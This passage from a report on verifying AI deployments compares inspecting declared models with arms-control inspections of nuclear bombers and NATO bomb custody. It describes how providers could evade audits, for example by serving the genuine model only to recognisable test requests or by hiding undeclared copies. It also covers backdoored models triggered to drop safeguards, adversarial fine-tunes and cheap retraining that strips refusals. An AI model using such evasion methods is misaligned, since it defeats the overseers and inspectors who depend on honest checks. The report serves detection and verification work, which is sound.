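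To check which configuration is running, the inspector needs the weights, the classifiers and the customers' requests, all of which are confidential. Scher and Thiergart suggest doing this in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, which they call "a tall order". Ordinary practice falls well short of this. According to noze, Amazon's Bedrock service, which gives companies access to AI models, does not log requests unless the customer turns logging on.

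### Statistical tests on the answers alone

An auditor without access to weights or logs can still send questions and study the replies. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a standard problem in statistics. The auditor sends the same prompts many times to a trusted copy of the model and to the suspect service. If $x$ and $x'$ are answers from the trusted copy, $y$ and $y'$ are answers from the suspect, and $k$ measures how similar two answers are, the test calculates

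$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)].$$

This is zero if both sets of answers come from the same distribution. One simple choice of $k$ counts the positions at which two answers have the same character. The auditor repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two sets and recalculates the value to find out how large it could be by chance.

The newer tests need fewer questions or detect rarer substitution. *KBF* (2026) uses obscure questions to which the genuine model gives a stable answer and a cheaper one often a different answer. Across 16 commercial services it detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved the provider money, and it did not raise a false alarm in any of 16 honest comparisons. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) considers a provider that diverts only some requests. If the genuine answers have distribution $P$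 and the substitute's have $R$, the auditor sees

$$Q_\epsilon = (1-\epsilon)P + \epsilon R,$$

and a small $\epsilon$ is harder to detect. With a few hundred requests, costing cents, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, detected services that diverted 10 per cent, and had no false alarms on 26 plain honest ones. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the same kind of test to the tools an AI agent chooses instead of the words it writes.

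Even a crude test might be enough to detect a fine-tuned cyber model. GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 1.5 per cent of OpenAI's advanced cyber requests. A tester could send three such requests to a service declared as Sol. If the requests are independent, the real Sol would complete all three with a probability of $0.015^3$, or about three in a million.

With identical weights, Fable and Mythos answer harmless questions the same way, so an auditor can't use those questions to tell which one is running. The auditor would have to ask for something that Fable blocks, and might have to continue the conversation for many turns before the safeguards react.

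The bigger difficulty is that the auditor learns only how the service treats the auditor's own account. Questions from an ordinary account can't reveal that somebody else has Mythos. A dishonest provider could also recognise the test. Karvonen and colleagues mention one that runs the proper model only for requests at temperature zero, the setting an outside auditor can check most easily. An aircraft inspector would have the same problem if the owner chose which bomber to show.

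### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. Most of a language model's calculation consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, so a simple example gives the flavour. Suppose the developer claims that $AB = C$. A verifier can pick a random column of numbers $r$ and check whether

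$$A(Br) = Cr.$$

This takes far less work than multiplying $A$ by $B$, and a wrong $C$ will almost certainly fail the check. Practical systems build on such random checks. The developer first commits to the weights, much as with a hash, and the verifier then checks a short proof about the weights without seeing them.

These proofs used to be very slow. People still quote the figure from zkLLM, a 2024 system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through Llama-2-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports a run of zkLLM's public release that took about 25 minutes on a different card. By late 2026, researchers had proved passes through much larger models in much less time.

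| System | Model | Proving time | Hides the weights? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2-13B | 803 s for one pass | Yes | Karvonen and colleagues |
| Sable (November 2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | No | Solberg |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | About 9 s per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | Yes | Solberg |

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports a 40- to 64-fold improvement over zkLLM per parameter and token. A Sable proof for a 4,096-token request costs about 6.4 cents on one GPU and takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens. Anthropic announced its own system, FlashProve, in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). FlashProve's model uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for any one token, which helps explain the system's speed. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve,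 its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times, which makes it impractical to prove every conversation but feasible to prove a sample.

Sable and FlashProve are fast but have limitations. Solberg warns that roughly 19,000 Sable proofs would together leak the weights, so Sable suits models whose weights are already public. FlashProve by default proves only one token of an answer, and its optional check of every token is less strict. Both systems replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole numbers, because a proof needs an exact calculation. Sable's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same next token as the original at only 86.3 per cent of positions in a standard text. The developer would therefore have to serve customers the whole-number version, or the proof would cover a slightly different model from the one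 they use.

Song tries to avoid this by leaving the normal service unchanged and proving randomly chosen pieces of its calculation, within a tolerance for rounding. At the default settings, a provider could substitute just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Lowering the threshold from one half to one tenth requires more samples and increases the proving work by a factor of about 6.6. The main demonstration so far used a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

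A proof that $W$ produced an answer would hold for both Fable and Mythos, so, like a matching hash, it doesn't show which one is running. For Fable, the proof would also have to cover the classifiers' risk estimate and the choice between $W$ and Opus 4.8. For Mythos, the developer could prove that the customer was on the approved list without naming the customer. Classifiers are presumably much smaller than the main model, so covering them should take only modest extra computation, but Sable does not cover them, and FlashProve-Next covers them only if the provider commits to them separately.

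### How many to inspect

Nobody will check everything, so the result depends on the sample. Suppose a country declares 30 conventional bombers, two of which are secretly nuclear, and inspectors open up five chosen at random. They miss both if both are among the 25 they leave alone:

$$1 - \frac{25}{30}\times\frac{24}{29} = 1 - \frac{600}{870} \approx 0.31.$$

The chance of finding at least one is 31 per cent. Three such visits with a fresh random choice each time would raise it to about 67 per cent. To reach 95 per cent in a single visit, the inspectors would have to open 23 of the 30 aircraft.

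AI sessions are far more numerous, which turns out to help. If 0.1 per cent of the sessions in a developer's log used a restricted configuration and inspectors check 3,000 at random, the chance of catching at least one is

$$1 - 0.999^{3000} \approx 0.95.$$

The number of sessions inspectors must check depends on the share that is restricted and hardly at all on the size of the log. If a share $p$ of sessions is restricted, inspectors need to check about $3/p$ sessions at random to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. For a share of 0.1 per cent, that means about 3,000 proofs, which would cost under $200 at Sable's price for a medium-sized model.

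But random sampling is much better at detecting routine use than rare use. In a log of ten million sessions, a share of 0.1 per cent is 10,000 sessions, which is a substantial programme. If a state used the restricted configuration only ten times, the same sample would have only a 0.3 per cent chance of including any of those sessions. Ten sessions with a capable hacking model might be enough for a serious attack, whereas two hidden nuclear bombers make little difference to a large nuclear force.

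The calculation also assumes that inspectors can recognise every restricted session they draw. If only a tenth of restricted sessions contain a request that Fable would have blocked, the share of sessions they can identify falls to 0.01 per cent, and they need to draw about 30,000. The developer must also commit to the contents of the log before it learns which sessions the inspectors want, for instance by publishing a hash of the log every day. Otherwise it could rewrite sessions it did not want them to see.

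Above all, the log has to be complete. If the developer leaves out the restricted sessions, even checking every entry would not find them.

### Correct declarations and complete declarations

A declaration is *correct* if everything on the list is as described, and *complete* if the list includes everything it should. Inspectors can test correctness by choosing listed items and examining them. To test completeness, they have to search for items the owner has not declared, possibly in places the owner has not declared either. The 31 per cent above is the chance of finding an error among 30 declared bombers, and does not include the chance of finding an undeclared bomber elsewhere.

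Completeness is difficult but not hopeless to verify for aircraft, because a B-52H is nearly 50 metres long and the last one left the factory in 1962. A model is a file that can fit on a portable drive. At 4 bits per parameter, the 400.7 billion parameters in the FlashProve test take up about 200 gigabytes. Someone who copies the file still needs suitable chips to run the model, but those chips don't have to be in a declared data centre.

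None of the methods described so far can detect undeclared copies. The hash of a declared file remains correct however many other copies exist. An undeclared chip receives no signature request, and its sessions don't appear in the log that inspectors re-run. Inspectors can't run statistical tests on a copy unless they have an address to send questions to. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a correct calculation exists for a particular answer, but not that the developer's other machines were idle.

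Both verification studies address this problem. Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking that declared uses of computing power are compliant and checking that there are no undeclared uses. To rule out undeclared uses, inspectors have to account for everything the known data centres do and establish that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips.

### Securing the weights and combining evidence

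Scher and Thiergart propose tracking AI chips from the factory, since few companies can make them, rather than relying on finding secret data centres. Inspectors would then count the chips on site and install cameras, or the chips would transmit their own location. In known data centres, strong security would prevent the model's weights from being taken out, and inspectors would closely monitor activity. If this works, every copy of the model will be in a place where the other methods can be used.

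One of their proposals for preventing secret training could also help keep model weights from being copied out. They suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections within each group but a very slow connection to the outside. Text needs little capacity, so the model could still answer customers. A 200-gigabyte file would take more than two days to send over a one-megabyte-per-second link, long enough for monitors to notice. This only works if the security is in place before anyone makes a copy, because nobody can recall a file that has already left.

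Operators can also hide work in known data centres. Both studies therefore propose a system in which the operator records what each chip did, inspectors re-run part of the record, and the operator shows that too little chip time is left over for a violation. This suits a ban on training very large models, because such training needs a huge amount of computing. It is less suited to finding a restricted configuration. If the records are accurate to 1 per cent at a site with 100,000 chips, the work of 1,000 chips can remain unexplained. Solberg served 32 conversations at once from a 32-billion-parameter model on a single GPU. A frontier model needs more chips than that, but 1,000 is probably plenty.

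Baker and colleagues limit their study to activities that use thousands of chips over several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller ones. A small team with an undeclared hacking model may fall below that threshold.

The main proposed safeguard against cheating combines six largely independent layers of evidence: security features in the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If the layers were fully independent and each had a 50 per cent chance of missing a violation, all six would miss it only $0.5^6 \approx 1.6$ per cent of the time.

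But the layers can fail together. In a hidden data centre, nobody has installed network taps or sensors or is asking the chips for signatures. Only the three layers that depend on people remain, so with the same invented numbers the chance of a miss rises to $0.5^3$, or 12.5 per cent. States could also use these three layers soonest. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until research progresses substantially, and Scher and Thiergart think most of the mechanisms they describe need years of development, although physical inspections could often substitute for them.

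How well whistleblowing works depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. Building a secret data centre involves a great many people, but switching off a classifier for one account in a declared data centre may involve only one or two.

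## Checking whether a model's weights were changed for a restricted capability

An inspector can learn from a hash that somebody has fine-tuned a model, but not whether they were training it to write more polite emails or to break into computers. To find out, the inspector has to study how the training changed the model. This matters for models like GPT-5.6-Cyber, but it doesn't help with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share their weights.

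### What fine-tuning does to the weights

A training program changes the weights in small steps. At each step it takes a few examples, measures the model's error $L$ on them, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In the simplest version, with a step size $\eta$,

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\,\nabla L_t(W_t).$$

After $T$ steps the developer has a new model $W' = W + \Delta W$, where

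$$\Delta W = -\eta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla L_t(W_t).$$

$\Delta W$ is the sum of many small updates, one for each batch of training examples. If the examples have little in common, the updates partly cancel out, but if they are all about hacking, the effects of what they share add up from step to step and leave a pattern specific to hacking that inspectors can look for in $\Delta W$.

A low-rank adapter restricts the weight change $\Delta W$ to the product $BA$ of two thin matrices. A developer can add $BA$ to $W$ and delete $B$ and $A$ instead of keeping them in a separate file, which leaves a weights file that looks like any other.

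An inspector who has the original could still recognise a merged adapter, because any table of numbers is a sum of simple pieces,

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top},$$

where $u_i$ and $v_i$ are single columns of numbers and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the piece. An unrestricted change to a 4,096 by 4,096 table can have 4,096 pieces. If it comes from an adapter made of a 4,096 by 16 and a 16 by 4,096 table, it has at most 16, apart from some faint noise due to rounding. This would show how the developer made the change, but not what it was for.

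The size of $\Delta W$ is a poor guide to its effect, because a small adapter can be enough to bring out an ability the model already has. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier work by Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning usually adds only a thin "wrapper" around existing abilities.

### With both versions of the model

An inspector is in the best position with both $W$ and $W'$. If the model is private, the company would have to hand over both files, or let the inspector's program examine them inside an attested machine and report only the result. Anybody can download the original for a fine-tune of a public model. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) reports more than 3,000 such fine-tunes of Llama-2 7B alone on Hugging Face.

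Subtracting one file from the other gives billions of numbers with no obvious meaning. Zhong and Raghunathan interpret them using the pieces in the sum above. If $a$ is the column of activations entering a table of weights, fine-tuning changes what comes out by

$$W'a - Wa = \Delta W\,a = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i \cdot a)\,u_i.$$

The training therefore pushes the output along the directions $u_i$, and the strongest directions are the most likely to reflect what the model learned. Zhong and Raghunathan's program takes the 20 strongest from each of two tables in every layer. It runs ordinary conversations through the model and records how closely the activations line up with each direction. The program flags a new conversation if its alignment with any direction falls outside the range recorded so far.

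The program was tested on models trained to drop their safeguards when a secret trigger appears in the request. In eight of nine set-ups it flagged at least 93 per cent of the triggered conversations and wrongly flagged fewer than 1 per cent of ordinary ones. In the ninth it flagged only 67 per cent of the triggered conversations, probably because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were also common in the ordinary ones. These rates are for single conversations, so they don't measure how often an inspector would misjudge a whole model.

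In another experiment, which is closer to an inspector's job, they ran a million conversations through three public chat models without looking for anything in particular, and checked which conversations lined up most strongly with each direction. In Qwen 2.5, 26 directions related to emoji, compared with one or two in each of the other models. Qwen then used emoji in half of its answers to 50 suitable prompts, against 26 per cent for OLMo and 6 per cent for Llama 3.1. Zhong and Raghunathan think nobody had documented this tendency before.

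An inspector might discover a hacking fine-tune in the same way, as long as some of the conversations are about hacking. The method can't reveal a behaviour that never comes up in them, and it can miss one that does. For example, political content made up roughly 2 to 4 per cent of OLMo's fine-tuning data, but none of the directions related to politics.

The inspector can also compare the two models' activations instead of their weights. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, do this as follows:

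1. They feed 10,000 pieces of random web text to both models.
2. For each of the first five tokens, they subtract the original model's activations $h_j$ in the middle layer from the fine-tuned model's activations $h'_j$, and average the result over all the texts: $\bar\delta_j = \mathbb{E}[h'_j - h_j]$.
3. They translate $\bar\delta_j$ into the words it most resembles.
4. They add a magnified copy of $\bar\delta_j$ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers unrelated questions, which exaggerates whatever the training taught it.

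Training one of their models only on lists of numbers had given it a preference for cats. When they applied the fourth step and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer began with "a cozy cat coffee".

To measure how informative this is, Minder and colleagues gave the results to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each of 33 fine-tuned models had learned. The models had between 1 and 32 billion parameters, and the agent could also put five questions to the original and the fine-tuned model. It identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91 per cent of the models, compared with 39 per cent for an agent that could only ask questions, even with 50 questions. For specific details, the rates were 30 per cent and 1 per cent.

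However, these models were unusually easy to read. Each had trained on one narrow subject, such as false facts about baking cakes, so the pushes added up. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the agents no longer scored above the grade for naming the topic. The mixing also made the models learn the false facts less well, although the loss was fairly small for two of the three. The broad training that turns a raw model into a chatbot left hardly any trace.

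OpenAI hasn't published the mix of data behind GPT-5.6-Cyber. A company that wants a useful product would probably include a lot of general data, so the traces might be faint even if the company isn't trying to hide them. All 33 models in the test were fine-tuned, so the results don't show how often the agent would attribute a purpose to a model that had none.

### With only the suspect version, or only the training data

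A developer may refuse to hand over the original weights or claim to have lost them. Zhong and Raghunathan tried applying their method to the fine-tuned weights alone. It still detected every trigger for some models but did little better than chance for others.

An inspector may be able to use an older version of the model for the comparison instead. Minder and colleagues also compared fine-tuned chat models with the raw versions that preceded chat training, and their agent did about as well as before. An inspector investigating a new cyber model might therefore be able to use an earlier general-purpose version from the same company.

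Without a related model to compare against, the inspector must rely mainly on questioning the model. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, show how weak this can be and how much access to the training data helps. Their auditor is an AI agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4, that investigates a fine-tuned model and scores its risk from 0 to 10. They tested it on eight fine-tunes designed to undo the safeguards of OpenAI models and on five harmless ones, auditing each one 20 times. The harmful fine-tunes were difficult to detect because each training example looked innocent on its own.

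The table shows the share of audits of harmful fine-tunes that raised an alarm when the threshold was set so that 1 per cent of audits of harmless fine-tunes raised a false alarm.

| What the agent could use | Harmful fine-tunes detected |
|---|---|
| Questions to the original and the fine-tuned model | 1.4% |
| A standard test of 330 harmful requests | 19.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% |
| Questions and the training data | 20.3% |
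| Questions, the training data, summaries of it, tests tailored to the suspicion, and the ability to run code | 56.2% |

The training data was the most useful source because the agent could use it to decide what to ask about. An agent that looked at only a few examples could miss harmful ones that made up one in a hundred, but summaries of the whole training set solved this problem.

The inspector also has to know that the developer used this data. One way to check is to repeat the training from the declared starting weights and compare the final weights with the developer's, although rounding differences would probably keep them from matching exactly.

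All eight harmful fine-tunes made the models more willing to answer, and none of them was meant to add a skill. An auditor could easily recognise training data for a hacking skill, since it would presumably look like hacking exercises. But a company training a model for defenders uses much the same exercises, so it would be harder to tell whether the training was for attack or defence.

### How many alarms would be genuine

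A detection rate of 56 per cent with 1 per cent false alarms sounds respectable, but what an alarm is worth depends on how rare prohibited fine-tunes are. Suppose that a provider hosts 100,000 fine-tunes and one in 1,000 is prohibited. The agent would then flag about 56 of the 100 prohibited ones and about 999 of the 99,900 permitted ones. The chance that an alarm is genuine is

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.562}{0.001 \times 0.562 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 0.053,$$

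or about one in 19. The other 44 prohibited fine-tunes would escape.

This could still be worthwhile for a company screening its customers. Egler and colleagues put the cost of a simple audit at about $1, compared with an average of $120 for the fine-tuning itself. Human experts would have to examine about 1,055 cases instead of 100,000. But no government could accuse another of a violation based on a 5 per cent chance that one had occurred.

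If the errors in the two audits were independent, auditing every flagged model a second time would raise the share of alarms that are genuine to 76 per cent, but lower the share of prohibited fine-tunes caught to 32 per cent. The errors are probably not independent. One harmless model, trained on Kashmiri text, scored high partly because it did sometimes answer harmful requests, and a second auditor could easily find the same thing.

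Starting with better grounds for suspicion helps more. If inspectors audit only fine-tunes that a laboratory made for security work, and one in ten of these is prohibited, then 86 per cent of the alarms are genuine at the same rates.

The 1 per cent false-alarm rate is uncertain because it rests on a single false alarm in 100 audits of only five harmless models. When the threshold was set so that none of these audits raised an alarm, the detection rate fell from 56.2 to 6.2 per cent. If the true false-alarm rate were 3 per cent, only about one alarm in 54 would be genuine in the first example.

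Egler and colleagues got steadier results when another agent reviewed ten audits before deciding. When the audits used only questions and the training data, this method had a detection rate of 49.4 per cent and raised no false alarms. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4, is an old model by now, and the choice of auditor affected the results in their tests, so a current model would probably do better.

### What a capability test can establish

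Inspectors could test whether the model can hack instead of looking for traces of training. A working exploit would show that it can, but a failure would show only that it did not succeed with the instructions, tools and time they gave it.

The chance of detecting a capability depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds at a task 1 per cent of the time will fail all of 20 tests with a probability of $0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$, but will succeed at least once in 300 attempts with a probability of $1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$. An attacker looking for flaws in a copy of a program at home can make 300 attempts, although one working on a live network would risk discovery.

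Testers can strengthen a negative result by trying hard to bring the ability out. For example, before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in 2025, its researchers trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch.

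For hacking, the researchers used 264 challenges from public competitions. Afterwards the model did slightly better on professional-level challenges, though within the margin of error, and it remained behind OpenAI's o3. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 per cent of the professional-level ones. In five simulated computer networks, every model they tried scored zero unless it received hints.

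OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed this work and concluded that the model had not reached the "High" risk level in either field. This is much better evidence than a test of the model as released, but Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have brought out everything the model could do, because their training set was small and their tools were simple. O'Brien and colleagues say much the same about their own attacks, which give only a lower bound on the worst case. A finding that a model lacks a capability therefore applies only to the methods tried so far, and it weakens as methods improve. Egler and colleagues also point out that a model may look harmless in testing and still have a dangerous ability.

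Comparing test scores can also fail to reveal a fine-tune. OpenAI trained gpt-oss specifically for hacking, but an inspector who compared its scores before and after would have had no good evidence of this. The inspector would have missed very little under an agreement that restricts what models can do, but would have missed a violation under one that restricts what developers may train models for. Finding that violation would require access to the weights or the training data.

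### How long a removal lasts

Once inspectors are satisfied that a developer has removed an ability, they need to know whether they could detect an attempt to restore it and respond before the owner finished, as with the switches in the B-52H. The time they have depends heavily on how the developer removed the ability.

Refusals are the easiest safeguard to undo. Wallace and colleagues reduced gpt-oss's refusal rate for unsafe requests to nearly zero while preserving the model's general abilities.

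Training a model to forget what it knows is not much more durable. O'Brien and colleagues report that at most a few hundred steps of further training consistently undo existing methods. In their tests, even training on unrelated, harmless text quickly made a leading method ineffective, so an ordinary customer could restore the knowledge by accident. Zhong and Raghunathan took a model that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous material and, without retraining it, recovered 77 per cent of its original score on a biology test and 39 per cent on a hacking test.

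O'Brien and colleagues tested whether it works better to leave the material out of training entirely. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove documents about dangerous biology. The stricter filter discarded every document containing two or more terms from a long list, which removed 8 to 9 per cent of the collection. The models trained on filtered data did as well as the others on general tests but much worse on questions about dangerous biology.

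The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of text about the subject. The filtered models still resisted relearning it after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by the older methods.

The attempt was cheap compared with the original training. Each model had originally trained on 550 billion tokens, so

$$\frac{305\ \text{million}}{550\ \text{billion}} \approx 0.00055,$$

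or about one part in 1,800. The attempt took about 17 hours on two chips, which is 34 chip-hours. At the same speed, the original training would have taken roughly 61,000. At a rent of, say, $4 per chip-hour, that is about $136 against $245,000.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker who can pay $136 can probably pay ten times as much, and suggest that good training data may be the bigger obstacle. The biology collection they used, together with related data sets and tests, cost its makers more than $200,000, and the collection covers only material that is fairly harmless. Good data looks easier to get for hacking, since Wallace and colleagues took their 264 challenges from public competitions.

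Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that the user supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, the model could use it. Adding one of the older methods helped, but no combination withstood further training and supplied passages used together.

The filter probably also has to be thorough. For gpt-oss, OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology data sets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but no such reduction. After similar further training, the two models did about equally well on biology.

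O'Brien and colleagues think that filtering works for precise knowledge from a few documents, but much less well for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with anything. Hacking doesn't fit neatly into either group, because it requires some specialised facts but also a good deal of programming, tool use and persistence. When gpt-oss failed at hacking tasks, it was usually because it managed its time poorly, used tools clumsily or abandoned promising approaches too early.

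The Chinese company Moonshot AI has since provided a test on a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026 and trained without cyberattack material. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33 per cent.

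The score would have risen by 57.5 points from one model to the next with the hacking material. It still rose by 48 without it, so leaving the material out prevented only about a sixth of the increase. The rest presumably came from K3.1 Pro's general improvement. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* advertises major advances in coding, and much of the skill needed for hacking is programming skill.

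This was a milder treatment than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3, which has 3 trillion parameters. Moonshot therefore seems to have left the material out of the later training only, so K3's existing hacking knowledge, which may have been extensive, probably remained in the weights. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers examined K3 in July and found it the best public-weight model they had seen at offensive hacking, although well behind the leading American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping. A model trained from scratch without such material might have scored below 81 per cent, but testing this would require a company to repeat the most expensive part of its work.

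An inspector who read K3.1 Pro's later training data could confirm that the cyberattack material was missing, yet the model would still be much better at hacking than its predecessor. The data would show what Moonshot had trained the model for, but would be a poor guide to what it can do. Moonshot said when it announced the model that it would publish the weights on 4 November. Once a model's weights are public, anyone with enough chips can train it further, and inspectors would need a copy of the modified model to compare it with the original.

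## Controlling the weapon or the user instead of the platform

The converted B-52Hs and Kimi K3.1 Pro illustrate how hard it is to show that a platform cannot do something. A government can instead leave the platform able to do both jobs and keep control of something the platform needs for the dangerous one. NATO has done this with American bombs for allied aircraft since before the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. AI companies try something similar when they decide who may use their strongest models.

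### American bombs for allied aircraft

Several European members of NATO have dual-capable fighters that would carry American B61 bombs in a nuclear war. NATO states that these allies provide the aircraft voluntarily, equip them and train the crews, while the United States keeps "absolute control and custody" of the bombs. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's public handbook on nuclear weapons, defines custody as responsibility for controlling who can move a weapon, hand it over or get near it.

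Neither NATO nor the United States has officially disclosed where the bombs are. In *Menzingen Verification Experiment*, a report for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Podvig (2023) estimates that about 100 of them are at six air bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. They are kept in vaults under the floors of the aircraft shelters, with up to four in each vault. In peacetime, an allied fighter could be parked above four bombs and be unable to use any of them. On the highest alert, with a bomb loaded, it could take off in less than 15 minutes.

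American custody keeps Belgium from using a bomb on its own. But the United States can still release the bombs whenever it chooses, so custody gives Russia only part of the reassurance it might want.

### What certification, wiring and codes contribute

Before an allied crew can use a nuclear bomb, the United States must certify that the aircraft and the bomb work together. *F-35A reaches milestone test with refurbished nuclear gravity bombs* (Heflin) describes the last flight test for the F-35A's design certification, in which test pilots dropped two test versions of the B61-12, a refurbished model of the B61. According to Breaking Defense (2024), the certification covers the F-35A but not the F-35B or F-35C, and the B61-12 but not older B61s.

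*Dutch F-35s Take On A Full Nuclear Role*, from The War Zone (TWZ), reports that the certification dated from October 2023 but that the programme office did not announce it until March 2024. In November 2023, after a Dutch commander had mentioned an "initial certification" on social media, The War Zone asked the US Air Force about it and got no answer. US policy also prohibits officials from releasing information about allies' dual-capable aircraft.

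The Air Force plans to eventually have all its own F-35As in a nuclear-certified configuration. Its fleet would then have no conventional F-35As to distinguish from nuclear ones, so rules about observable differences would be useless.

A certified aircraft also carries equipment called Aircraft Monitor and Control, which the crew uses to check the state of the bomb, make it safe, arm it and set its fuze. The US Air Force has test procedures for this equipment on its own aircraft and on those of the host nations. Without it, a pilot could carry a B61 but could not prepare it to explode. The equipment serves the same purpose as the switch and connectors missing from the B-52H, and an inspector trying to verify its absence would face the same argument about hidden circuits.

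The bomb itself can be locked with a *permissive action link*, a coded switch that prevents anyone from arming it without the right code. The American chain of command withholds that code until the president authorises use. People sometimes confuse this switch with a *stronglink*, which keeps electrical energy away from the parts that set off the explosion until it receives a particular pattern of pulses. According to the handbook, a human must enter one of these patterns, which cannot be stored in the weapon. Designers choose patterns unlike anything lightning or static electricity could produce, because stronglinks are mainly meant to prevent accidents rather than unauthorised use.

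The Department of Defense also controls the people who have access to nuclear weapons. Anyone with unescorted access must pass a security investigation, a medical screening and an interview, and is re-evaluated regularly. Under the two-person rule, at least two trained people must be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, and each must be able to notice if the other does something wrong.

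An allied nuclear strike needs the aircraft, its control equipment, a bomb and a code, so an inspector only has to establish that one of them is missing. Nobody will show an inspector the codes. The bomb is the most promising item to check, because it is a physical object that contains radioactive material and needs well-guarded storage.

### Looking for bombs that should not be there

Podvig proposes that the United States and Russia move their shorter-range nuclear weapons from bases to central storage and let inspectors check that the old storage sites are empty. The aircraft and missiles would stay dual-capable. Neither side would have to reveal how many weapons it has or how they work, because the inspectors would never examine a weapon.

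Existing practice makes this easier than it sounds. Russia stores these weapons apart from the aircraft and missiles that would deliver them, at 12 national storage sites and about 35 smaller ones near bases. A special directorate of its defence ministry looks after them and hands a bomb to the flight crew only when the bomb goes onto an aircraft that is ready to take off. Satellite images clearly show the fences around the storage sites and around the American vaults, except at Volkel in the Netherlands.

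UNIDIR tried out such an inspection on 8 March 2023 at a former air defence site near Menzingen in Switzerland. The Swiss Armed Forces acted as hosts, and the organisers based the rules on those of New START and the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe. It worked roughly as follows:

1. The host declared the site with a diagram that marked its boundary and the buildings where weapons could be.
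2. Satellite images gave a baseline for checking the diagram. According to Open Nuclear Network's *ONN Partners with UNIDIR on Menzingen Verification Experiment*, images also covered the lockdown, to ensure that nobody removed anything while the inspectors were on their way.
3. The inspectors visited the site with an escort.
4. They used radiation measurements to confirm that selected items in storage were not nuclear.

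*Ceci N'est Pas Une Bombe* (Lepowsky, Kreutle and colleagues, 2023) describes two measurement systems, one for neutrons and one for gamma rays. Plutonium gives off both. Highly enriched uranium is harder to detect because it emits few neutrons, and heavy metal easily absorbs most of its gamma rays. A container that gives off little detectable radiation could therefore be harmless or well shielded. The team also supplied radioactive sources for the measurements. In principle, these help reveal shielding, because a wall thick enough to hide a bomb would also weaken the radiation from a known source passing through it.

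Podvig concludes that the experiment demonstrated the approach in practice. It did demonstrate the procedures, but it was a weaker test of detection. Switzerland has no nuclear weapons, so the inspectors could show that they would clear a non-nuclear object, but not how often they would miss a concealed bomb. The hosts also helped make the exercise work, which a government with something to hide would not do.

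The larger limits come from the proposed agreement. Inspectors would visit only declared sites. Podvig does not think they need a right to search elsewhere, because weapons require special storage and each country knows where the other's storage is. That assumption is reasonable in peacetime, but Podvig also estimates that Russian troops can keep weapons outside storage for days and perhaps weeks. A host who guessed the date of an inspection could drive the weapons away before it was announced, and images taken after the announcement would miss the removal.

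Either side could also bring the weapons back in a crisis. Podvig accepts this but expects it to be "a deliberate and highly visible step". The distance they must travel adds to the restoration time $t_R$. The storage site that serves the Kaliningrad region is more than 1,000 kilometres from its parent site, whereas a bomb in a vault under the aircraft needs only a lift and a loading crew.

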